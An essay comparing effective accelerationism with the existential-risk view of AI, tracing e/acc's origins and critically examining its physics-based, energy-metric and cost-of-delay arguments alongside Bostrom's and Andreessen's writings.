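# Effective accelerationism, existential risk and the moral weight of the far future

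## Effective accelerationism, existential risk and the premise they share

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, to go as fast as possible. Its main opponents hold the existential-risk view, which is that lowering existential risk matters more than reaching advanced technology sooner. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity or its descendants could become. People in both camps take seriously the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They also give great weight to a future that could last millions of years, but they disagree about whether that future is a reason to hurry.

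### How e/acc began

The movement grew out of audio chats on Twitter. Two of its pseudonymous founders, "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord", described its beginnings to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in an early 2023 conversation, roughly transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Between five and twenty people would talk at three or four in the morning about the meaning of life and where technology was going. They bonded over a dislike of AI safety advocates and of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many effective altruists had come to see AI as a leading threat to humanity. Jezos said the group "decided to troll them a bit", and thought a user called Zesty came up with the name.

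bayeslord gave a more serious motive. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper on inventions that could let a few people destroy civilization, and bayeslord took it to recommend world government and predictive policing under total surveillance. That reading is harsher than the paper deserves, since Bostrom was analysing what it would take to stabilise such a world. But the fear of a "panopticon" run in the name of safety has stayed with e/acc ever since.

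According to Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a tweet in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". That July, Jezos and bayeslord set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which bases the case for speed on the claim that physics favours ever more capable forms of intelligence. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, were among the technology figures who adopted the label. Asparouhova thinks it spread because it answered a decade of public hostility to the technology industry that went well beyond the dispute over AI.

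On 1 December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, an AI hardware company. Forbes had matched details that Jezos let slip with public facts about Verdon, and a forensic analyst had compared recordings of the two voices. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos. Forbes justified naming him by citing his growing influence, but Pirate Wires (2023), a technology outlet, called it doxing, which means exposing a person's identity against their wishes.

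Verdon explained the disguise in a July 2026 interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, for the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. He told John Greer, who was working with Hsu on a documentary, that he had felt watched at Google and had picked a name that would make people think of Amazon. He also said that he had played a character. In his account, social media rewarded the extremes of any dispute, so he took the one opposite AI safety, wherever his own opinions lay between them. His longer texts and interviews are therefore better evidence of what he believes than his tweets. Both founders have said, for instance, that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord prefers to call "reliability engineering".

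### What it took from Nick Land

Older forms of accelerationism go back to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. The theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word, in 2008 according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), or in a 2010 book according to Vincent Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026). Land had described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human beings and their resources, and he did not expect humans to survive the process. He told a conference in 1994, "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." He left academia after a breakdown, moved to Shanghai, and re-emerged in the 2010s as a theorist of the anti-democratic online right.

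The e/acc founders adopted Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Jezos and bayeslord credit him in a footnote. Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in that sense.

Effective accelerationism departs most clearly from Land in its politics. Land wanted authoritarian city-states run by computers, whereas Verdon says he fears that one company or government will control the strongest AI and reduce democracy to an illusion. He wants AI power spread as widely as possible, largely through open-source software. He and bayeslord also turned Land's forecast into a moral programme. When Hsu asked what he would tell a frightened young scientist, Verdon recommended choosing whatever work most helps civilization climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use, from a planet's supply to a star's to a galaxy's.

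Effective accelerationists differ in how far they depart from Land on the fate of humanity. Lê draws a sharp contrast between Land, who foresaw extinction, and e/acc, which promises that the machines will serve us. He relies on Andreessen, who wrote that "all the machines work for us". But the founders, Jezos and bayeslord, declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Jezos considered himself a post-humanist. In 2026 Verdon hoped for a symbiosis of people and machines, but he also expected some minds to separate from humanity entirely and said he was at peace with that.

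### Where the existential-risk view came from

The philosophical root of the opposing view is a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and the Earth would stay habitable for perhaps another billion years.

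Bostrom made this into a field of study. He defined existential risk in a 2002 paper and argued the next year that reducing it should usually take priority over faster technological development. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, brought the subject to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six and judged AI the largest source of that risk. Ord and his colleague William MacAskill are leading advocates of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it.

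A second source of concern about AI was online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which by Asparouhova's account turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. His blogging led to the forum LessWrong. For years the technology industry treated such people as harmless philosophers, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that AI carries a risk of extinction.

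The camp's best-known figures now include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, but many people who accept the same basic argument work at AI companies and think careful developers should build the technology first.

Some critics regard the dispute as one between branches of the same movement. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism; the first four are older schools of thought about enhancing human beings, building superintelligence and settling space. In a 2024 paper Gebru and Torres traced the group to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that accelerationists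 and "doomers" both use imagined utopias and apocalypses to justify building AI and to draw attention away from the harm it does now. The writer Ozy Brennan replied that the label treats quite different philosophies as one movement. Still, both camps do reason from much the same picture of a vast future, though their shared ancestry does not settle whether either reasons well from it.

### The two camps in 2026

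By late 2026 observers disagreed about whether e/acc had succeeded or died out. Technology figures close to it had backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and Andreessen became an adviser to the White House, according to Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that he was aligned with the administration and that his side had won the fight against over-regulation, "at least for now", though he allowed that the pendulum might be swinging back. Others thought the technology industry had made a bad bargain, as in 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* ("decel", for decelerationist, is e/acc's insult for its opponents). A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *the slow death of the accelerationist*, called the movement mostly dead because, once everyone agreed that AI mattered, believing in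 it no longer set anyone apart. The argument over extinction had spread well beyond the forums where it started. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a bestseller. Tucker Carlson gave close to half an hour of his talk show to Land's ideas about AI, in an episode that The New Yorker says millions saw. Verdon recorded his own interview in Berkeley, at a venue he called "the belly of the beast", for a documentary aimed at a general audience.

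### The shared premise

The premise is that a future life counts no less for being distant in time, and that very many people could yet live. Bostrom cautiously estimated how many in 2013. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for another billion years, and each lives about a century, then 10<sup>16</sup> lives lie ahead, tens of thousands of times as many as all the people who have lived so far. Settling space would make the number vastly larger. Torres, writing as a critic in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, explains the argument that because the universe will stay habitable for trillions of years, most of the people who could ever exist would live after humanity has left Earth.

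Longtermists accept the premise as it stands. The e/acc founders hold something close to it but measure value differently. Jezos and bayeslord value the growth of intelligence and civilization, and Verdon rejects adding up pleasure and pain, preferring to measure how much energy a civilization captures and how long it lasts. They share the longtermists' concern for the far future, but don't necessarily value it by the number of lives in it. Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI will cause deaths, does count lives, though mostly those of people who could be saved soon.

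Both sides need a way to compare uncertain outcomes to draw a conclusion from the premise. The usual method is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, even a tiny change in probability has a huge expected value, which is why some philosophers distrust the method at that scale.

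Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a yearly rate *r*, something worth *V* today is worth *V*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> if it arrives *t* years from now. At 1 per cent a year, one life today outweighs about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now. The premise rules out discounting lives merely because they come later, but it allows discounting them for the chance that they will never exist. If humanity runs a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and an expected-value calculation has to reduce the weight of lives beyond that point accordingly.

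The premise also assumes an impersonal standard, which counts the interests of everyone who might ever exist. By this standard, if all births stopped tomorrow, the loss would include every good life that could have followed. A person-affecting standard counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the same event would be bad only for those now alive, who would grow old with nobody to look after them. Only the impersonal standard gives the far future its enormous weight. Someone who prefers the person-affecting standard can still argue for speed or for caution, but the argument has to rest on the hopes of people living now and the dangers they face.

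### Two conclusions and four questions

Accelerationists who accept the premise conclude that progress should be as fast as possible, because delay postpones a future of immense value and prolongs exposure to dangers that better technology could remove. Defenders of the existential-risk view conclude that safety should come first, because a catastrophe would forfeit all of that future, while a delay would lose only a very small part of it.

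Which conclusion follows depends on four questions:

1. Does reaching the future sooner make it better? The cost of delay is the value lost because a good future starts later than it could have. It may be trivial beside a future of a billion years, or it may grow with every year of waiting.
2. Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk? Background risk is the yearly chance of disaster that continues for as long as advanced AI is not in place, and speed shortens the exposure to it. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the creation of superintelligent AI ends in catastrophe, and haste may increase it.
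3. How likely is an AI catastrophe, and would delay make it less likely? Extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer.
4. Would AI successors make up for the loss of humanity? If intelligence is what matters, as the e/acc founders hold, a universe full of thriving machines could be a success even with no people left in it. Most of those who fear extinction would call it a catastrophe, or would at least want to know first whether the machines can feel anything.

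## The accelerationist argument from the growth of intelligence

The founders of e/acc rest their case for speed on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord describe the growth of intelligence as the latest stage of a process older than life, and they urge people to help it along. They wrote the text quickly, as a list of loose points. In order, the argument goes like this:

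1. When a source of energy drives matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. Futures in which it has done so are exponentially more probable.
2. Life is one result. Living things take in energy and give off heat, and by making copies of themselves they do more of both.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, because a creature that can spot patterns finds resources sooner.
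4. Companies and states are larger organisms made up of many minds. Capitalism steers resources to whichever of them are useful to civilization as a whole, so it too is a form of intelligence.
5. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilizations that capture more energy.
6. People ought to help bring about what the universe favours.
7. Free competition does this better than central control.
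8. So people should speed up technology, above all AI, and oppose attempts to slow it or plan it.

Almost all of this argument consists of claims about how the world works. The duty first appears at point 6. Jezos and bayeslord introduce it in a single sentence, saying that e/acc aims to acknowledge the principle and also "help its acceleration". They later write of following the "will of the universe", but they put that phrase in quotation marks themselves, so they probably did not mean that the universe literally wants anything.

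### What the physics shows

Most of the physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It concerns free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. In the simplest case this is *F* = *U* − *TS*, where *U* is the total energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Sunlight and food supply plenty of free energy, but a bucket of water at room temperature supplies none, even though its molecules are moving.

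England started from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. Suppose that a small system in surroundings at temperature *T* goes through a series of changes and gives off an amount of heat *Q*. Crooks compared the probability of that series with the probability of the same series running backwards:

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = *e*<sup>*Q*/*kT*</sup>

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that gives off more heat is harder to undo. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, for example, the forward series is about 22,000 times as likely as the backward one.

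In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England used this to work out how much heat a thing must give off when it copies itself. Let *g* be the rate at which it makes copies, *δ* the rate at which copies fall back into their raw materials, *q* the heat released per copy, and Δ*s* the change in internal entropy per copy, in units of *k*. Then:

ln(*g*/*δ*) ≤ *q*/*kT* + Δ*s*

So anything that copies itself fast and lasts well must give off a minimum amount of heat. England estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times this minimum. But the minimum only limits what replicators can do and does not cause anything to replicate; an electric heater, for example, gives off far more heat than a bacterium without copying itself.

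England introduced dissipative adaptation, the idea that the e/acc founders borrow, in a 2015 paper. He compared two outcomes that a system driven by an outside force could reach from the same starting point. Their relative probability depends on how much energy each final state holds, how easily the system can reach it, and how much work the system absorbs and then gives off as heat on the way. If the first two factors are about equal, the outcome reached by absorbing more work tends to be more likely, because a burst of absorbed energy can carry the system over a barrier, and the system can't easily return once that energy has been lost as heat. Over time, the system's structure comes to reflect the force that drove it and can look designed.

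That does not mean driven matter always ends up capturing more energy. A system may absorb a lot of energy on its way to a state where the driving force hardly affects it. England and his colleagues found something like this in 2021 with a swarm of small flapping robots, which spent most of its time in the arrangements where the flapping jostled it least.

Jezos and bayeslord therefore claim more than England's work supports. They make a minor error in citing a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which treats three separate results as one. More seriously, they misapply Crooks's exponential. It compares a process with its own reversal, but they apply it to rival futures, as if physics made a civilization that captures more energy exponentially more likely than one that captures less.

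At the scale of a civilization, Crooks's relation rules out almost nothing that anyone would think of doing. A burning match gives off roughly a thousand joules, which is more than 10<sup>23</sup> times *kT* at room temperature, so nobody sees a match unburn. The relation permits both building a city and burning one down, because both give off an enormous amount of heat.

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing link. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) starts from the principle that a driven system takes whichever path produces entropy fastest. It concludes that any long-lived technological civilization will climb the Kardashev scale, and that the climb is "not optional or cultural". This is close to what Verdon believes, but physicists disagree about whether the principle is a law at all. Dobruskin's *Thermodynamics approach to near future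 of civilization* (2021) also applies thermodynamics to civilization and measures its development by energy, but it predicts that energy production will peak, after which either the planet's resistance forces it down to a lower level or civilization collapses. Thermodynamics can hardly have settled the matter if the two papers reach such different conclusions. They probably differ mostly because of their assumptions about resources and technology.

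Verdon has lately drawn on a different theory. He told Hsu that he was working with people from the school of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who models the brain as constantly trying to reduce its own surprise. In Verdon's account, a system must predict its surroundings to persist, and this goes together with capturing more free energy. But the two theories use "free energy" differently. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains that Friston's "free energy" is a quantity from information theory that measures how badly a model fits sensory data. In Friston's theory, an organism tries to make this quantity as small as possible. Predicting well may be linked to capturing fuel, but Verdon would have to show this, since the shared name is not evidence of a link.

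Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), which is sympathetic to the movement, accepts that people should align themselves with the will of the universe. But it suggests that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

It is still true that living things and economies need free energy, that matter driven by an outside source of energy can organise itself in surprising ways, and that human energy use has grown enormously over the past two centuries. But this growth is a historical trend that can stop. Britain uses less energy than it did in 2000, although its economy is larger.

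### Energy instead of happiness

If growth is the goal, the movement needs a way to measure it, and Verdon chose energy. In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he defended this measure as an alternative to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most pleasure and the least suffering. He linked that view to effective altruism, though many effective altruists reject it.

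His main objection to happiness as a measure is that people can game it. Someone could stimulate the brain's reward system (philosophers call this wireheading) or scroll TikTok forever, and feel good while everything around them decayed. He also thinks counting suffering leads to odd priorities, such as the pain of farmed shrimp, though this won't persuade anyone who believes shrimp feel pain. Energy, by contrast, is a physical quantity that anybody can measure, and he argued that there are few ways to game it. He rejected economic output as a measure because the value of money keeps shifting.

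In 2026 he gave Hsu a deeper reason. He argued that pain signals that an animal may be about to die and pleasure signals that it is doing well, so both are noisy estimates of its chance of persisting. He suggested aiming at persistence itself, and said he wanted to maximise the "coherence time" of civilization, which is roughly how long it holds together.

Verdon may well be right about why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a signal. When a patient is certain to die within days, her pain is no longer a useful signal about her chances of survival, and her doctors still try to relieve it.

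Energy use is easier to game as a measure of civilization than Verdon suggests. Humanity stands at about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, according to *Members Only*, an online discussion of how to define flourishing. One reader there joked that H-bombs must be a hundred times more civilized than A-bombs, since they harness a hundred times as much energy. Verdon's condition that a civilization must also persist answers that objection, but not the problem of efficiency. He told Hsu that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model needs a computer cluster that draws about a megawatt, although he thinks the cleverest people still beat it in many respects. By energy alone, that cluster would count for 50,000 brains. Verdon's own company is trying to make AI use less energy. He could reasonably reply that using less energy for each thought leaves more for further thinking,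 but then he seems to value the thinking itself.

He also has to say how to weigh a civilization's energy use against its persistence. The obvious way is to count the total energy it uses over its lifetime. The Sun puts out about 2.2 billion times as much power as the Earth receives from it. By that measure, a civilization that captured all the sunlight falling on the Earth for a billion years would score lower than one that captured the Sun's entire output for six months and then died out. Verdon would surely reject that ranking, but he has not offered another formula.

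The hardest case for Verdon's measure is two civilizations that capture the same energy over the same time, such as the full output of a star for a million years. In one, trillions of people fall in love, argue about mathematics and bring up children. The other consists of machines that take planets apart to build more machines, and none of them thinks or feels anything. By Verdon's measure the two civilizations are equally good, and the machь­ines' civilization would be better if it captured 1 per cent more energy.

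Jezos and bayeslord hold that unconscious minds lose out to conscious ones, so an accelerationist could answer that the empty civilization would never last. Even if that is true, energy would only be a reliable sign that conscious minds are present, and most people would still prefer the first civilization because of those minds. The accelerationist could instead accept the result. Verdon comes near to this when he says that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics. But physics has no term for "good" either, and he uses that word freely.

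It makes more sense to treat energy as a rough gauge. People with access to more energy have generally lived longer and more comfortably, and a civilization that can harness a star can do a great deal for its members. *kardashev for kindness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should judge how advanced a civilization is by its ethics as well as its technology. This view is compatible with wanting more energy, but it requires checking whether the energy does any good.

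The movement's stated goals fit this looser reading better than they fit Verdon's measure. Fridman read out four of them on the Lex Fridman Podcast from an early post, *What the F\* is e/acc?*:

- Harness more energy as a species, which in the short term almost certainly means nuclear fission.
- Increase human flourishing through policies that favour population growth and economic growth.
- Create artificial general intelligence, which the post calls the greatest force multiplier in human history.
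- Develop transport between planets and stars, so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth.

Human flourishing appears there as a goal in its own right. Listing it would be unnecessary if energy were the only measure.

### Variance and the limits of planners

None of this is yet an argument against regulation, since a government could plan a climb up the Kardashev scale. The founders think such a plan would fail, and one of their reasons comes from evolutionary biology.

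In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the simple version that the founders use, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, let *f<sub>i</sub>* be that type's growth rate, and let *f̄* be the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share, so that d*p<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *p<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*), and it follows that:

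d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*)<sup>2</sup> = Var(*f*)

Suppose that half of an economy uses a method that grows at 2 per cent a year, while the other half uses one that grows at 6 per cent. The average growth rate starts at 4 per cent and rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the better method spreads. If the two rates were 0 and 8 per cent, the average would start in the same place but rise four times as fast. Selection also reduces the variation it depends on, because the slower method disappears, so the system needs a steady supply of new experiments. Rules make everyone do the same thing, which is why *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* treats over-regulation as a threat to progress.

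The founders' other reason is that planners cannot know enough. Regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system. Information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and a corrupt official near the top can damage everything below. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets in 1945, arguing that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central office could gather it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon applied the argument to AI by asking listeners to imagine a company in which 10,000 people all report to one chief executive. Even an AI in that job would struggle to absorb their reports, predict what would happen and direct them all. Real companies use layers, so that an engineer revises her code daily while a manager checks on five people once a week.

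Verdon also draws on his work on quantum computers, where engineers spread information over many parts so that no single fault can destroy it. He thinks power over AI should be spread out for the same reason. He gave the example of OpenAI's board, a handful of people who nearly brought down the leading AI company when they dismissed its chief executive in November 2023.

This argument is persuasive about how to find good products, and the record of planned economies supports it. It is less persuasive as a general argument for letting AI develop freely, because "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means the rate of growth, and a method can grow whether or not it does anybody any good. For example, the market has selected for slot machines and endless TikTok, both of which Verdon himself despises.

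In 2026, Hsu put the main difficulty to Verdon, suggesting that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as possible so long as the chance of things going very badly for humans stayed low. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive innovation comes from the same extreme events that a cautious society would try to prevent. He is partly right, since a regulator often can't tell in advance which strange idea will turn out to be valuable. But he conflates variance within a population with variance in the fate of the whole population. Fisher's theorem concerns the first kind, the differences between members who exist side by side. When bad start-ups fail and good ones grow, the economy as a whole improves. An experiment that kills everyone leaves no survivors for selection to act on. A society can forbid that experiment and still allow thousands of risky start-ups.

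Verdon's appeal to chaos is also in tension with his own optimism. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he used it to reject other people's forecasts of AI doom, but he also said that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". He justified this by saying that physics is the only firm starting point we have. But the work of England and Crooks shows that the physics he relies on does not predict that civilizations will grow, let alone that life in them will get better.

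Verdon told John Greer, who joined Hsu for the 2026 interview, that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance with central control is necessary. In his view, the centre should exert very little control because very little information reaches it. His model is the Federal Reserve, which sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI along those lines, but he thought that no current proposal had the right scope and that it was best to have no regulation for now.

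### From fact to duty

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilizations that capture more energy, that would not settle whether people ought to help. David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Facts entail a duty only when combined with at least one premise about what is good or right.

A reader's comment beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* applies this to a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. He then explains the nitrogen cycle in great detail. His science may all be correct, but it gives him no reason to let her die.

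When Fridman asked whether one should be wary of reducing human life to an equation, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. That is true, but an aeroplane obeys gravity too, and its designers take account of gravity to keep it in the air. Similarly, every possible policy on AI, including a complete ban, obeys the laws of thermodynamics, so we can't use those laws to decide which policy to choose.

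Accelerationists can answer Hume in at least three ways. One is to say that resistance is pointless. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, and that people can only avoid causing needless suffering on the way. If he is right, nobody has a duty to stop progress, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but there would also be no need for a movement to speed it up. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025), a Techdirt essay that Andrew Pam reposted, objects that presenting a technological imperative as inevitable subordinates human dignity to it.

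Verdon doesn't consistently believe that progress is inevitable. He blames green movements for closing Germany's nuclear power plants, which implies that campaigners can stop a technology in a large, rich country. He also thinks AI policy would have turned out badly if nobody had argued for acceleration. He can still fairly say that progress is hard for any one group to stop. If half the world slows down and the other half doesn't, the slower half loses influence, and its values may disappear. This gives people who want a say in the future a practical reason to keep up, but no reason to prefer a race to an agreement that would slow everybody. Verdon opposes such an agreement because he expects that enforcing it would take a tyrannical world government.

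A better answer is that civilization needs growth to survive, and everything else people value depends on its survival. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that because we cherish life and consciousness we have a responsibility to scale them up, "because the options are to grow or die". With Hsu he imagined two versions of the Earth. One keeps accelerating and develops the technology to deflect an asteroid, while the other has settled into a controlled dark age and is wiped out by it. This argument has no gap between fact and duty, because it begins from a value that nearly everyone holds.

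If growth matters because it protects what we care about, then it is a means, and it stops mattering wherever it endangers those things. People then have to compare the dangers of going faster with the dangers of going slower. "Grow or die" also leaves out most of the possibilities. A civilization that took an extra twenty years to develop advanced AI would still be growing. And growth at today's pace has to end. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes a calculation by the science writer Adam Becker that if energy use keeps growing at its current rate, in 3,700 years humanity will need the output of every star in the observable universe. Verdon accepts that the speed of light limits growth. So any civilization that lasts will eventually have to grow more slowly, and presumably it can do so without dying.

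Verdon's last answer is to state the value outright. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said the core thesis of e/acc is that a process of adaptation brought us here, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". Hume would not object to the logic, because "good" is now among the premises, but we still have to decide whether to believe that premise. In its favour, the process produced every mind that has ever existed and everything those minds have made, and it seems ungrateful, even arrogant, to decide that it should stop with us.

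But the same process also produced smallpox and drove most of the species that ever lived to extinction. Coming from this process is a poor reason to approve of everything it produces, and Verdon himself doesn't. He told Hsu that every species has a "parasitic class", and he wants AI power spread widely so that such people cannot seize it. By the founders' own account, adaptation produces parasites as much as it produces scientists, so Verdon must be using some other standard when he sides with the scientists. It looks like the ordinary one, on which it matters whether people are free and whether their lives go well.

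He sometimes appeals to that standard openly. When asked about the risks of AI on the podcast, he said that a larger civilization could support more people, and that "out of responsibility to those humans" we have to bring about the greater future. This moral argument for growth doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

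## The accelerationist argument from the cost of delay

Accelerationists can argue for speed without appealing to physics. If a future life counts as much as a present one, and far more people will live once humanity has settled space, then every year of delay loses an enormous number of lives that people could have lived. Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate of that loss. The first half of his paper makes about as stark a case for hurrying as anyone has made, though he was not arguing for acceleration and ends by putting safety first.

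### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by saying that suns are heating "empty rooms". An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people whose lives are worth living, but any energy that goes uncaptured in the meantime is lost permanently.

Bostrom calculates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that the supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and makes two estimates of how many people each star could support.

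The cautious estimate counts only biological humans. Bostrom supposes that 10<sup>10</sup> of them could live around an average star, slightly more than live on Earth today. The other estimate allows for digital people, or minds that run on computers. He assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star.

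The last step turns a population into a loss per second. Suppose that *N*(*t*) people are alive *t* years after settlement begins, and that the energy will last until a fixed date *T* years from now. Starting *d* years late shifts the whole schedule back and cuts off its last *d* years, when the population is at its full size, *N*<sub>max</sub>. If each life lasts *L* years, then:

lives lost ≈ *N*<sub>max</sub> × *d* / *L*

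So the cost per second is the same even if people need many millions of years to spread across the supercluster. Bostrom does not state a value for *L*, but his figures imply about a century, or 3.2 billion seconds.

| | Biological people | Digital people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> |
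| Lives lost per second, from these inputs | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Lives lost per second, as Bostrom gives it | over 10<sup>13</sup> | about 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Starlight per person, if the average star is like the Sun | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts | 38 watts |

The biological figure is right, but the digital figure is about three times too high. Bostrom later describes the digital figure as "more than" 10<sup>29</sup>, which would be true only if a brain needs fewer operations than he assumed. Some retellings also overstate the biological figure as a hundred trillion lives per second. These errors don't affect the argument, because the numbers are so large.

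The row on starlight is not in Bostrom's paper, but it helps show what he assumes. The huge digital figure depends on capturing nearly all of a star's light, not on minds far more efficient than ours, since each digital person would have 38 watts to run on, about twice what a human brain uses. In the biological case, each person would have about a fifth as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is far more than anyone could need. Bostrom also mentions an estimate of 10<sup>46</sup> lives per century, a hundred million times his own digital figure. He sets it aside because it assumes a civilization could make good use of all the lost energy, and no known technology comes close to that.

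Even by the cautious estimate, one second of delay prevents more than 250 times as many lives as there have been people so far. One year of delay prevents 10<sup>21</sup> lives, which is 100,000 times Bostrom's later estimate of how many the Earth could hold over its next billion years.

An accelerationist can therefore concede that AI may be only one of many things that space settlement needs, and that getting it a year earlier might bring settlement forward by just half a minute. That half-minute would still be worth about 10<sup>15</sup> lives, more than any charity that helps people alive today could save.

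### Who has to accept the numbers

Bostrom addresses the paper to utilitarians, but he thinks many other people should be troubled by the waste. The conclusion still follows for someone who values friendship, character or art as well as happiness, if that person accepts two conditions: one person's good life counts in full however many other people also have good lives, and it counts the same whenever it happens. He adds that only a significant part of what someone values has to meet the first condition. He also assumes the lives would be worth living, which seems fair for a civilization that can settle a supercluster.

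He is less convincing when he says that the argument still holds if the future is discounted somewhat. At a constant 1 per cent a year, even 10<sup>29</sup> lives count for less than one life today if they lie more than about 6,700 years ahead, and crossing the supercluster would take far longer. For the argument to hold, the discount rate would have to be tiny or fall towards zero over time.

"Lives lost" usually refers to people who die, but Bostrom is counting people who would never exist. A couple who decide not to have children have not killed anyone, and many people think the same is true of settling the universe later than we could. The missing lives count as a loss by the impersonal standard, but almost none of them count by the person-affecting one.

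### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues for growth on more immediate grounds. He believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that societies which stop growing fall into infighting and collapse. He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says that rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth forever. He gives AI the central role because he thinks intelligence drives all other progress.

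Andreessen hopes to start a feedback loop in which more intelligence and energy make goods cheaper, until physical things cost as little as pencils do now. Cheap goods would allow many more people to live. He follows the economist Julian Simon in calling people "the ultimate resource", because their ideas make everything cheaper still. He thinks the world's population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion, about six times today's, and go far beyond that once people settle other planets.

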